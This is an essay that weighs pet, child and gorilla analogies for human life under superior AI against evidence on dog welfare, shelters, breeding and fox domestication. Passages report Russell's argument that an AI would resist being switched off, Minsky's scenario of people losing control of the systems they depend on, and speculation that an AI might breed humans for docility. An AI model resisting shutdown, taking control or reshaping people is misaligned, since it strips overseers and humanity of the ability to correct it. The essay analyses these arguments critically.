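# Pets, wards and protected species as models of human life under superior AI

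## Who compares humans under AI to pets, children or gorillas, and what do they claim?

Nobody has lived alongside artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human abilities, so many people who expect it describe that future by comparison. Humans might live as pets do in a household, as small children do with a parent, or as gorillas do now, in whatever habitat a stronger species leaves them. The pet comparison is more than 160 years old. The gorilla comparison became standard in the 2010s, and the parent-child comparison drew wide attention in 2025, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that AI should feel towards people as a mother feels towards her baby.

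Each comparison has a stronger party, the *keeper*, and a weaker one, the *dependant*. The keeper may be a pet owner, a guardian, a state that protects a species, or an AI. The keeper's decisions largely determine how well the dependant's life goes. *Superior AI* means an AI system, or a group of them, so much more capable than humans that humans could not overrule it. A chess program that can beat every grandmaster does not meet this definition, because people can still turn it off.

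Some speakers have used these comparisons to frighten and others to console, and journalists have more than once confused the two.

### Pets

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off as a result. Humans generally treat their domestic animals kindly, he wrote, and machines would have good reason to do the same because they would need people to fuel and repair them and to build new ones. Yet he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine on earth. Butler was at least half joking (the letter includes a passage on the courtship of steam engines), but it contains both the reassurance and the alarm that later writers expressed separately.

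The best-known version comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Darrach (1970) interviewed him for *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine profile of a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and one of incalculable power months later. Several colleagues told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic, but both forecasts were far too early.

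Minsky's worry did not depend on the timetable. Darrach described a country whose power grid, airlines and food distribution already relied on computers, and whose government would probably hand them economic planning and much of its military strategy. Minsky argued that if something went wrong, switching off a system that ran a nation's economy or defence would be like cutting off its food supply, and would leave the country at the mercy of the Soviet Union, which he put only about three years behind. Once computers had control, he said, people might never get it back and would survive only if the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

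In context, then, becoming a pet is the good outcome within a disaster. It is harder to tell whether Minsky meant the word "pet" seriously. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that before a visit in 1993, a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to print any outrageous remark unless Minsky stood by it three times. The line may be showmanship, but the reasoning about dependence that leads up to it fills several paragraphs and does not rely on it.

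In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, Liversidge (1987) asked Shannon, the founder of information theory, whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, easily. He saw no limit to what machines might do, since microchips kept getting smaller and faster, and he could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". He did not say how the robots would treat people. He also said he was "rooting for machines", but that was earlier in the interview, in reply to a question about chess computers.

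Later readers have guessed at the attitude Shannon left unstated. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents the line as a warning about superintelligent AI in its headline, but as a comment on companionship, love and loyalty in the article itself. The question about friendship gives the second reading a little support. Neither fits very well with Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which reports that he thought machines could think but doubted that they would take over. Most likely he was describing a gap in ability and had no particular view of who would be in charge.

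Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak meant his comparison of humans to pets to be reassuring. At a technology forum in Austin, Texas, in June 2015, he said that the idea of intelligent machines running everything had once scared him but now comforted him. According to Fortune (2015), he expected robots to be in charge within some hundreds of years, to treat people much as people treat dogs, and to do a good job of it. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reports one of his reasons, that machines smarter than people would realise they need people. He also said he had begun feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night, on the principle of doing unto others. The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* presents his remarks as a warning in its headline, but also reports him saying that humans would at least have been the machines'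 original gods, and conceding that if the machines did turn on us, it would come as a surprise.

Wozniak's first reason is the same as Butler's, and neither explains why machines that had surpassed people at everything would still need them. The appeal to humans as the original gods also assumes that machines would care who made them.

More recently, the economics writer Noah Smith compared AI, rather than humans, to an animal. In February 2026 his pet rabbit accidentally bit him, and he washed the finger and thought no more about it. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, points out that a tiger would have killed him. People mostly keep animals that they can train and, if necessary, hold down. Smith likens AI to the tiger and says that everyone will sleep next to it from now on. His comparison is a reason to doubt that people could keep a superior AI as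 a sort of domestic animal, since that arrangement depends on the owner being stronger than the animal.

### Gorillas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the gorilla comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). He begins by noting that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to what their brains can do. If machine brains came to surpass human ones in general intelligence, the resulting superintelligence could become very powerful. The fate of humanity would then depend on what it did, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Bostrom adds that humans have an advantage because they move first.

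Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, named the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). According to the Cato Institute's review of the book, the problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world containing much more intelligent machines. Russell imagines asking gorillas how they feel about their ancestors having accidentally started the line that led to humans. He says gorillas have no future except the one people allow them. He meant this as a warning, and a longer extract in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) ends with his statement that we do not want to be in that position.

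Unlike pets, gorillas were never taken in by people. Humans gained power over them as a by-product of pursuing other things, and most of the people whose choices affect gorillas will never see one. In a piece carried by the North Carolina public radio station WUNC (2014), the physicist Marcelo Gleiser read Bostrom's example as a case of survival through human goodwill, in which poachers kill gorillas while other people work to preserve them. His reading treats the gorilla as a protected species and gives the comparison a hopeful side that Bostrom and Russell had no reason to dwell on.

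### Welfare, autonomy and security

The question "Would it be so bad to be a pet?" is hard to answer because it combines several questions. Three of them matter for every dependant, human or animal.

- *Welfare* is how well the dependant's life goes for it: its health, comfort and enjoyment, and its freedom from suffering.
- *Autonomy* is how far the dependant directs its own life by its own judgement.
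- *Security* is how likely good treatment is to last if the keeper's interests, mood or identity changes.

Wozniak's dog shows that welfare, autonomy and security can differ widely. A dog that eats steak every night in a house where somebody loves it probably scores high on welfare. It has little autonomy, because someone else decides when it eats, when it goes out, whether it breeds and where it lives. Its security depends on its owner continuing to treat it well. Wozniak started feeding it steak because of an idea he had about robots, and he could stop if he had a different idea. If he died, the dog would get whatever the next owner chose to give. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, treats that exposure to an owner's whims as a loss of freedom in itself, even where the owner is kind.

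A wild gorilla has far more autonomy than the dog because it spends its day as it pleases, but a change in land policy in a distant capital could wipe out its group. Low security is the only thing the two animals have in common. Someone who calls life as a pet comfortable and someone who calls it precarious may therefore both be right, since a pet can be comfortable without being secure.

### What an analogy can establish

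The comparisons above are arguments from analogy, or could become arguments if somebody filled them in. Such an argument starts from a known case with a known outcome. It finds features that a new case shares with the known one, and concludes that the new case will turn out the same way. Applied to pets, it runs:

1. Dogs are much weaker than their owners, depend on them, and for the most part live well.
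2. Humans would be much weaker than a superior AI and would depend on it.
3. So humans under a superior AI would, for the most part, live well.

The conclusion holds only if the features humans would share with dogs are what make dogs' lives go well. Weakness and dependence clearly aren't, because broiler chickens share them and live badly. Dogs must have something that chickens lack, perhaps the affection of the people who keep them, and the argument gives no support to its conclusion until someone shows that humans would have it too. Adding more similarities, such as warm blood and two eyes, doesn't help, since they aren't why owners treat dogs kindly.

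Butler argues in his letter that machines will be kind to humans because they will need us, just as humans are kind to animals because they need them. This can be questioned on two grounds. First, need may not produce kindness, since people need sheep and eat them. Butler saw this and replied that machines could not eat us, but that rules out only one kind of mistreatment. A keeper that needs a stock of dependants has a reason to maintain the stock, but much less reason to care how any one of them fares. Second, the need may not last. Butler granted that machines might some day develop reproductive organs of their own, and even that people would be eager to help them do it, which would remove his reason for expecting kindness.

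Minsky and Wozniak both compared humans under AI to dogs, but they drew opposite conclusions because they focused on different parts of the relationship. Minsky was thinking of an owner's power over a dog, and he gave reasons to think computers might gain such power. Wozniak was thinking of the care a good owner takes, but he gave hardly any reason to expect it from AI. Evidence that humans might lose control to AI is not evidence that AI would want to look after them.

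### Brock's objection

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, published on 28 September 2026, the essayist Mike Brock criticizes podcast guests who ask listeners to consider what humans can do to animals and then imagine being the animal. He says the gorilla comparison offers a picture of helplessness but does not establish which capacities would put people in that position, or how a machine's accomplishments would give it power over people who might oppose it.

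Instead of that explanation, Brock finds that the meaning of "smarter" shifts from better at a task, to generally smarter, to able to pursue a future of its own choosing. By the time the talk reaches extinction, the word combines several separate claims. Brock doesn't deny that serious definitions of intelligence exist. He cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and Bostrom himself, who has used the word roughly for skill at finding means to ends. These are different quantities, and a speaker who ranks machines above humans ought to say which one the ranking uses. If a system became superb at selling people things they don't need, we couldn't conclude from its sales figures that it understood what it was doing or that its customers were better off.

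This complaint seems fair about podcasts, but it has less force against Bostrom and Russell, who use the gorilla to illustrate an argument about power that they make separately. Bostrom's sentence about gorillas depends on his earlier claim that humans rule through their brains. Russell also offers a mechanism: a machine with almost any objective has reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Minsky had described another route in 1970, in which people hand over their vital systems until the losses from taking them back would be too great. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the reasoning of speakers on AI risk step by step, found six versions of an argument from the intelligence gap, made by four speakers. Its summary of the argument, which doesn't mention apes, is that a far more intelligent agent can model, predict and exploit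 less intelligent ones, so humans could not control it, bargain with it or contest its decisions, and the imbalance leaves them open to abuse. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) records a version with numbered premises. The second premise, which draws on the gorilla problem, is that if an AI had a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence, humans might be unable to control it.

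Joseph Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously, yet in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) he calls the inference from human dominance over other species suggestive but far from airtight. Human control over other species has limits, he notes, and intelligence may not be the best explanation of the control humans do have, even after allowing for culture and technology. More importantly, he argues that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will shape many of the processes that produce AI, though he leaves open whether they will do so well enough. This last objection is sharper than Brock's because it identifies a difference between the two cases that is directly relevant to the outcome.

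Brock also insists that a system can select actions that lead to a result without caring about it. That is true, and it matters a good deal for what we might owe to machines, but less for what they might do to us. A gorilla still loses its forest to a bulldozer even though the bulldozer feels nothing.

Defining superior AI as something humans could not overrule sets Brock's question aside without answering it. The definition assumes the imbalance of power, so a reader who doubts that any machine will ever have such power can treat the rest as a conditional. What follows also assumes that the superior AI does not set out to destroy humanity. Many people who worry about AI would reject that assumption. The most common pessimistic argument in *Why They Disagree*, with 14 versions from 12 speakers, ends in human extinction or something close to it. Still, the assumption is a modest one, because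 an AI with no wish to destroy people might dote on them, manage them for their own good, or barely notice them while it pursued something else. Humans already have each of these relationships with some weaker creature or person, and there are records of how the weaker party fares in each.

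## How well do pets live, and what does it depend on?

People who take comfort from the idea of living as an AI's pets usually have dogs in mind. Dogs have lived beside a more capable species for about 16,000 years, and there are now hundreds of millions of them. The way they greet their owners makes it hard to believe that the arrangement has gone badly for them.

*The canine model of AGI*, a 2023 post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, compares chatbots to dogs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) Cowen says babies and dogs already have a superhuman gift for manipulating humans. Owners buy their dogs clothes, toys and advanced surgery, and put up with scratched sofas. He attributes this treatment to selection. People supported the breeding of friendly dogs, and mostly put the nasty ones down or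 kept them away from children. He says dogs never tried to get rid of people, even though people sterilized many of them, because dogs that cooperated left more puppies. Similarly, he expects users to recommend the chatbots that please them, so that those chatbots spread and both sides gain. He wonders why so much debate about AI assumes that the two sides would have nothing to trade.

In Cowen's model, though, the AI is in the dog's position. People hold the power and decide which chatbots spread, which they couldn't do with a superior AI. If we swapped the roles, humans would have to please the AI, and the AI would decide which humans had children. The model also measures success by the number of descendants, but a breeding line can prosper while people sterilize or kill many of its dogs.

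A social media post that spread widely in 2026 puts humans in the dog's place. Deng Siyuan quotes it in Chinese in the Huxiu essay *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* ("Is AI taming humans the next episode after humans taming dogs?", 2026). According to the post, dogs stumbled on their equivalent of superintelligence 20,000 years ago, so for them the singularity (the point at which machine intelligence runs beyond human understanding) is long past. They live among marvels they take for granted, and beings whose thoughts they can't follow look after their every need. As a result, the post says, there are about a billion dogs, most of them fairly happy and hardly any of them working.

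Deng is unconvinced and argues that people have mostly shaped dogs as tools. Deng thinks cats fit the post's cheerful picture better, since they chose to live with people and get food and shelter in return for catching mice and providing company. But the post also makes claims about dogs that we can check.

### How most of the world's dogs live

A billion dogs is near the top of the usual range of estimates. *Disconnected Lives* (Grynkiewicz, Reinholz and Imbir, 2026), a review of research on the social life of dogs, puts the total at between 700 million and more than 1 billion. It also reports that 75–80% of these dogs range freely, belong to a whole community, or have only a loose tie to an owner. That leaves roughly 140 to 250 million living as the post imagines, with someone at home looking after them.

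It is uncertain how many of the others have an owner. According to *Reproductive Control in Dogs with Emphasis on Anti-GnRH Immunocastration*, most free-roaming dogs do, and fewer than 10% are truly ownerless. *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format* estimates that India has 62.1 million street dogs and 13.9 million owned ones, which is hard to reconcile with that. India's street dogs alone would make up 6–9% of all the dogs in the world. Part of the disagreement is probably about how ownership is defined, since a dog that sleeps outside one house and eats at three could be counted as owned or ownerless.

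Pet dogs in rich countries live a long time. *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) reports a median survival of 12.5 years, based on the records of 584,734 British dogs from 18 sources, including vets, insurers, breed registries and rehoming charities. Just under half of the dogs had died, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate also includes the years that the living dogs had already survived. The true median for all British dogs may be a little lower, because a dog that nobody registers, insures or takes to a vet is unlikely to appear in the data.

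Dogs on the street live much shorter lives. *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues, 2016) followed 364 pups from 95 litters in seven places in West Bengal. Observers walked the streets at least twice a day and recognized each pup by its coat colour and patches. Only 19% were still there at seven months. In their first month, while they stayed near the den, pups died mostly of natural causes. Once they began to wander, people became the main danger. Over the whole period, the researchers attributed 63% of losses to human influence, including poisoning, beating and traffic.

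In calculating that percentage, the researchers counted pups as dead if people, mostly children, carried them away and they didn't come back. Some of these pups became pets, but the researchers informally observed that most ended up abandoned and starved. Dogs that survive puppyhood have better but still poor prospects. The average lifespan of a spayed female on Indian streets is 3.8 years, according to *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare*.

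Having an owner doesn't close the gap by itself. In *Owned dog population profile, dog ownership and bite risk determinants*, researchers visited households in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, and returned later to see which dogs were still alive. Among the 937 owned dogs they could trace, the median survival age was 4.4 years, about a third of the British figure. About 30% of dogs did not live past their first year. The dogs in Antananarivo presumably lacked things that owners in Britain can buy, such as regular veterinary care and a safe place to keep a dog.

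Causes of death differ just as much. *Ecology and Demography of Free-Roaming Domestic Dogs in Rural Villages* reports the causes that owners near Serengeti National Park in Tanzania suggested for 1,103 dog deaths between 2010 and 2013. The owners blamed sickness for 43%, hyenas for 38% and people for only 3%. Sickness accounted for 27% of deaths in villages with a dog vaccination programme and 58% in villages without one. These are shares of deaths, so they don't show how much longer the vaccinated dogs lived. The hyenas typically killed dogs at the house, while the dogs were doing their job by trying to chase them off.

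Most dogs in Britain die by euthanasia. Pegram and colleagues (2021) studied anonymized records that VetCompass, a programme at the Royal Veterinary College, collects from ordinary veterinary practices. Vets had euthanized about nine in ten of the roughly 29,000 dogs whose manner of death was known.

Free-roaming dogs aren't always hungry or ill. *The Effectiveness of Dog Population Management*, a systematic review, cites a finding that about 49% of free-roaming dogs in India were emaciated. But *Spatial distribution and population dynamics of free-roaming (stray and semi-domiciled) dogs* reports that 76.6% of 1,125 free-roaming dogs in the Brazilian city of Foz do Iguaçu had an ideal body condition. More than half of the Brazilian dogs had an owner or a household, which may explain why they were in better shape.

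So the post's claim that somebody looks after a dog's every need is roughly true of a fifth to a quarter of the world's dogs. Its claim that most dogs are happy is harder to test, because nobody has measured happiness across the world's billion dogs. But it is difficult to believe when so many pups die within months of birth.

### What an owner decides

A pet dog in a rich country owes its long life to a home where someone else makes nearly all the decisions. The owner chooses its food and often gives it too much. In another VetCompass study, also from 2021, Pegram and colleagues found that vets had recorded 7.1% of 22,333 dogs as overweight in one year. That is surely an undercount, because vets don't always record excess weight, and surveys in which someone scores every dog's body condition usually find several times as many.

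An experiment on Labradors suggests how much food intake affects a dog's lifespan. Kealy and colleagues (2002) paired 48 dogs and fed one in each pair 25% less than the other for life. The dogs on the smaller ration lived a median of 13.0 years, and their partners 11.2. Wozniak offered his dog's nightly steak and chicken as a model of how robots ought to treat people, but that diet may not have been good for the dog.

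The owner also decides what company the dog keeps. Free-ranging dogs form loose groups, usually of two to ten, and come and go as they like. Most pet dogs in industrialized cities live with no other dog and meet others only briefly, often on a lead. Grynkiewicz and colleagues argue that steady company helps a dog recover from stress and that many urban dogs are deprived of it. They describe the comparison as a source of hypotheses, since the two groups also differ in food, disease and neutering, and they don't claim that free-ranging dogs have better lives overall.

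People can give a dog some of what other dogs would. Being near a familiar person reliably calms a dog, even one with a bad start in life. But people go out to work, and the dog can't follow. Salonen and colleagues (2020) surveyed Finnish owners online about some 13,700 dogs, and owners reported that about 5% had problems when left alone. Owners are out when this happens, so they may well miss the milder cases. They reported noise sensitivity in 32% of the dogs, which suggests that being left alone isn't the most widespread problem for pets.

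Owners control reproduction even more completely. Breeders choose their dogs' mates, and other owners usually prevent their dogs from mating at all. Neutering prevents many unwanted puppies. Some large studies link it with greater fear of other dogs or people, though Grynkiewicz and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Owners may also sell a dog or give it away, which can separate it from the person it is most attached to.

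Finally, the owner usually decides when the dog dies. In the 2025 financial year, people brought 2,586 dogs to San Diego Humane Society and asked for them to be put down, about 15% of all the dogs it took in (*Asilomar Accord Statistics*, 2025). The organization recorded all the dogs brought in for this purpose as not healthy and leaves them out of its adjusted intake total.

Many of these dogs were presumably old or in pain, and for a dying dog, euthanasia is far better than dying on the street. It is one of the clearest benefits of having a keeper. But the owner who decides whether the dog's life is worth continuing would also have to pay for its treatment and clean up after it.

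### What the law leaves to the owner

In most countries a pet is its owner's property. The owner can sell it or leave it in a will, and the animal can't own anything or bring a case in its own name. Cruelty laws limit how owners may treat their animals. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it a crime to cause an animal unnecessary suffering. It also requires keepers to take reasonable steps to meet an animal's needs, including a suitable diet and place to live, the chance to behave normally, and protection from pain and disease.

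These are real protections, and a street dog in West Bengal would be better off if they were enforced for it. But they leave the owner in charge. An owner in England may legally keep a dog indoors for most of the day, have it neutered and give it away. The Act's ban on unnecessary suffering doesn't apply to killing an animal in an appropriate and humane manner, even if the animal is healthy. A vet may refuse to put down a healthy dog, but the owner can look for another vet.

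Germany goes further and makes it a crime to kill a vertebrate without a reasonable cause. Simply being tired of a dog doesn't count as one. German civil law has also held since 1990 that animals are not things. This had limited practical effect, because courts still apply the rules about things to animals wherever no special rule exists, so people can still buy and sell dogs.

Pets can't report mistreatment, so enforcement of animal welfare laws everywhere depends on someone else, such as a neighbour or a vet, noticing that an animal is suffering. Much of what happens to a pet happens indoors, where outsiders are less likely to see it.

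A pet's security also depends on the law, however devoted its owner is. In 2023, after a series of fatal attacks, the British government added a type of dog called the XL Bully to the list of dogs banned in England and Wales. From February 2024 it was a crime to keep one without a certificate of exemption. To get the certificate, owners had to have the dog neutered and keep it muzzled and on a lead in public. The government also offered money towards the cost of putting the dog down. The rules may have been justified, since people had died, but they applied to gentle XL Bullies as well as savage ones.

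### Breeds that people love and harm

An owner's love and money may not be enough for a dog to live well. In flat-faced dogs such as pugs and French bulldogs, the features people love are part of what makes the dogs ill. *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, most of it from VetCompass. In a study of more than 2 million British dogs in 2019, 17.6% belonged to a breed with a shortened face, and the French bulldog was the most common breed among dogs under a year old.

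Dogs with severely shortened skulls can struggle to breathe, sleep or cool themselves on an ordinary day. They are also prone to eye ulcers, inflamed skin folds and difficulty giving birth. McGreevy and colleagues think the records understate the breathing trouble because owners and vets regard it as normal for the breed. More generous care can't fully solve these problems, since they come from the dog's shape.

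The size of the harm depends on which dogs we count. In one VetCompass study, the median number of disorders diagnosed each year was 24% higher in flat-faced dogs than in crossbreeds, after allowing for differences in bodyweight, sex, neutering and insurance. But of the 30 most common disorders, flat-faced dogs had higher odds of eight, lower odds of two, and no significant difference for the other 20. The study grouped 34 breeds, many of them only mildly flat-faced, so its results probably understate the harm to the most extreme breeds.

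Estimates of lifespan vary even more. *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, by Teng and colleagues, puts life expectancy at birth at 4.53 years for French bulldogs and 12.72 for Jack Russell terriers. The tables cover 30,563 British dogs, with an overall life expectancy of 11.23 years, as reported in *A new future for dog breeding*. McGreevy and colleagues repeat the French bulldog figure but call it a median, though it is an average. McMillan and colleagues put the breed's median survival at 9.8 years, more than twice as long.

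The most likely explanation is the breed's sudden popularity. Teng and colleagues built their tables from dogs that had died. If most French bulldogs are young because people have only recently started buying them in large numbers, most of those that die in any given year will be young too, even if the rest live to ten. McMillan and colleagues included living dogs, so their figure is probably more accurate, but it is still about two years below the 12.0 years they found for crossbreeds. For flat-faced purebreds as a whole they found 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 for purebreds with medium-length faces. This 1.6-year gap is much smaller than the four years that McGreevy and colleagues cite, but it is still a substantial loss of life for the sake of appearance.

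McGreevy and colleagues quote warnings from within the breeding community in the early 1900s that the bulldog's typical features were shortening its life. The warnings changed little, because buyers still liked the look. These dogs show that a keeper's fondness can be for something other than the dependant's welfare, in this case its looks.

### When a household gives up its pet

American shelter figures give an idea of how often pet ownership breaks down. Shelters and rescue groups took in 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2025, according to *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics* from the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. People adopted 4.2 million, and shelters euthanized about 597,000, including 320,000 dogs. The euthanasia rate was 8%, down from 10% in 2019.

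These figures are estimates. The data come from more than 13,000 organizations, according to The Association for Animal Welfare Advancement's *Tip of the Week* (2026), and the ASPCA's statisticians use a machine-learning model to produce national totals. The ASPCA's press release *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026) also gives a broader figure of 757,000 "non-live outcomes", which presumably adds animals that died in shelters without being put down. Best Friends Animal Society counts only 2.5 million shelter adoptions in the year, perhaps because its count includes different organizations.

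Strays made up 59% of the animals that came into shelters, and owners handed over another 30%, or about 1.7 million. *The relative benefits for environmental sustainability of vegan diets*, a study of pet food, gives two sets of estimates for the United States, one totalling about 147 million dogs and cats and the other about 228 million. So owners surrender about 1% of pets to shelters each year. If that risk stayed constant, a pet that lived 12 years would have a roughly 9–13% chance of being surrendered to a shelter. This rough calculation doesn't adjust for pets surrendered more than once, counts unwanted litters as household pets, and leaves out pets that owners abandon or give to friends.

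Owners often give up pets for reasons that have little to do with anything the animal has done. *Goodbye to a Good Friend* (Weiss et al., 2015) reports on a telephone survey of Americans who had given up a pet in the previous five years. Some 27% gave a family reason and 18% a housing problem, such as a move or a landlord who wouldn't allow pets. The largest group, 46%, named a problem with the pet itself, but that includes illness the owner couldn't cope with as well as bad behaviour. Only about a third of the pets went to a shelter, and slightly more went to friends or relatives. The ASPCA also says families find it harder to keep their pets where they lack access to veterinary care, pet-friendly housing or help with behaviour.

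Some owners who give up a dog have stopped caring about it, while others care a great deal but have lost their home or can't pay for an operation. In either case the dog loses its household, and it couldn't have prevented this by behaving differently.

### Welfare, autonomy and security

Dogs' welfare varies too much for a single score to be meaningful. One pup is poisoned at ten weeks and a Labrador dies at 13 after a comfortable life, though both need people about equally. A good life seems to require both veterinary medicine that is worth paying for and an owner who cares about the particular dog, has the money to act on it, and wants a dog whose body works. A superior AI might have no trouble with the money or the medicine. It is much harder to guess whether it would care about individual people and want them in a form that suited them.

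*Autonomy* is low for nearly every well-kept pet. Street dogs have far more of it and die much younger, but this doesn't prove that dogs must be confined to live long. They can be vaccinated and fed regularly without confinement, although protecting them from traffic may require it. It is unclear whether dogs mind the lack of autonomy itself, apart from the boredom and loneliness that come with it, and the answer may be different for people.

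Even in a happy household, a pet's *security* is weak, since it can end with a divorce, a lease or a change in the law. When an American family can't keep its dog, it can take the dog to a shelter, where another family, unaffected by the first one's troubles, may adopt it. Many of the roughly 1.7 million animals that owners give up each year probably find new homes this way. Humans under a single superior AI would have no other keeper to take them in.

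## Would a keeper leave humans as they are?

Dogs descend from grey wolves, but early domestication strongly favoured animals that were slow to attack or defend themselves, according to *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes*. A wolf pup given the same flat, food and vet as a pug would probably grow up miserable and make its owners miserable too. Anyone who hopes to live as an AI's dog therefore has to consider whether the AI would want people as they are now or people it had changed to suit itself.

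*Domestication* changes a population over generations through breeding under human control. Taming changes one animal during its life and has to be repeated with its young.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

The best-known experiment on domestication began in Siberia in 1959. Charles Darwin had noticed that domestic animals of different species share features that are rare in the wild, such as drooping ears and patchy coats. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected that all of these features came from breeding from tame animals. To test this, he took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, from Soviet fur farms.

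An experimenter put a gloved hand into each fox's cage and watched its reaction. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the first foxes were aggressive, frightened or both, but a few came forward to explore the glove. The researchers bred from roughly the tamest tenth, tested the cubs when they grew up, and repeated the process in every generation.

Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, described the scoring in 1999. Foxes that fled or bit went into the lowest class, those that tolerated handling into the next, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people into the one above. By the sixth generation the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Elite foxes made up 18% of cubs in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. Popular accounts often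 say that Belyaev produced tame foxes within ten generations, which is true of some of the foxes but not most.

The change was at least partly genetic. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of research on fur farming, describes a comparison between ordinary Finnish farm foxes and the offspring of foxes selected for tameness for more than 30 generations. The foxes bred for tameness were more willing to take food from a person's hand and had lower blood levels of the stress hormone cortisol, both before and after someone caught and restrained them. Crosses between the two groups fell in between, as we would expect if much of the difference was inherited. The groups were small, with at most 19 foxes in each. But researchers in Siberia also bred a separate strain for aggression. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms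 Behavioral QTL* reports that after more than 40 generations these foxes were hard to handle, while foxes from the tame strain were eager for human contact.

The lower stress levels suggest that a tame fox on a fur farm suffers less than an ordinary one. If so, breeding improved the fox's welfare without any improvement in its cage. A superior AI that wanted contented humans might likewise find it easier to change the humans than to give them what they currently want.

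### Did the other traits come with tameness?

Belyaev's foxes became famous for their friendliness, but reports also described floppy ears, curly tails, white patches, a longer breeding season and, later, shorter and wider faces. Biologists call these traits together the *domestication syndrome*. One popular explanation is that selecting for calm animals alters neural crest cells in the embryo. These cells give rise to pigment cells, parts of the skull and part of the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones, so altering them may also change coats and faces.

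The Huxiu essay that compares humans under AI to dogs treats it as settled that bodily decline and childlike traits are genetically linked to obedience. On that view, an AI that bred people only for docility would also change them in ways it did not choose.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute the evidence for the bundle of traits. Their main objection is that traits credited to selection in Siberia had already appeared in Canada. Belyaev's foxes came from a line that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had bred since the 1880s. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the trade, supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia, and mitochondrial DNA from 24 foxes in the experiment all traced back to Canada. The island's farmers had deliberately bred for white markings, and some of their adult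 foxes had floppy ears. A photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding one of his foxes in his arms.

These traits could still have become more common among the selected foxes, and some did, though by less than the popular story suggests. White patches appeared in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that stayed floppy beyond three weeks of age were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Some selected foxes had a longer breeding season, but no pups survived from matings outside the normal season. Both populations descended from few animals, so chance alone could have produced large genetic differences between them. The theory also predicts that, among the selected foxes, the tamer ones were more likely to have the other traits, but no one has shown this.

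*Evolution of the sheep coat* still repeats the older story. It describes the founders as wild and says that more than half the foxes had the traits after 50 years.

According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Trut accepted that under 10% of the farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive to begin with, but disputed that the history undermines her results. Other biologists, led by Dominic Wright, replied that the syndrome should mean the traits domestic animals share, whatever caused them. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) keeps the syndrome but attributes it to the cause named in its title.

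The evidence for the bundle looks weak, but the evidence for bred tameness is strong.

Tameness itself changed quickly because the founding foxes already varied in it. Lord and colleagues mention an experiment on dogs in which breeding from nervous animals changed behaviour within three generations. Belyaev's rats, whose ancestors had lived around people, changed within 13. He also tried wild river otters but gave up because few of them bred in captivity. Humans would be more like the foxes than the otters, since people differ widely in how readily they defer to others, and twin studies suggest that genes explain a fair part of such differences in temperament. An AI that bred people for docility would therefore have plenty of heritable variation to select from. It is much less certain whether people would change in other ways too.

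### Smaller brains

Writers who fear domestication by AI often point to brain size. Huxiu's essay says the brains of domestic pigs are 33.6% smaller than those of wild boar, and that brains shrank by nearly 30% in dogs and more than 23% in cats. Its explanation is that brains use a lot of energy, so an animal whose keeper provides food and safety can manage with a smaller one. It adds that human brains have shrunk from about 1,500 to 1,350 millilitres over the past 20,000 to 30,000 years, as people settled down and divided up their work.

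In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord, Larson and Karlsson found good support for a reduction in brain size relative to body size in only one species, the pig. Much of the difficulty is in choosing which wild animals to compare with domestic ones. They point out that researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses. Another comparison used wild sheep whose lineage had split from that of domestic sheep's closest living relative more than a million years earlier. Giant dog breeds have small brains for their size, but average-sized dogs don't differ significantly from modern wolves, which aren't the dog's ancestors. Even the pig result is open to question, because domestic pigs and wild boar have interbred for so long.

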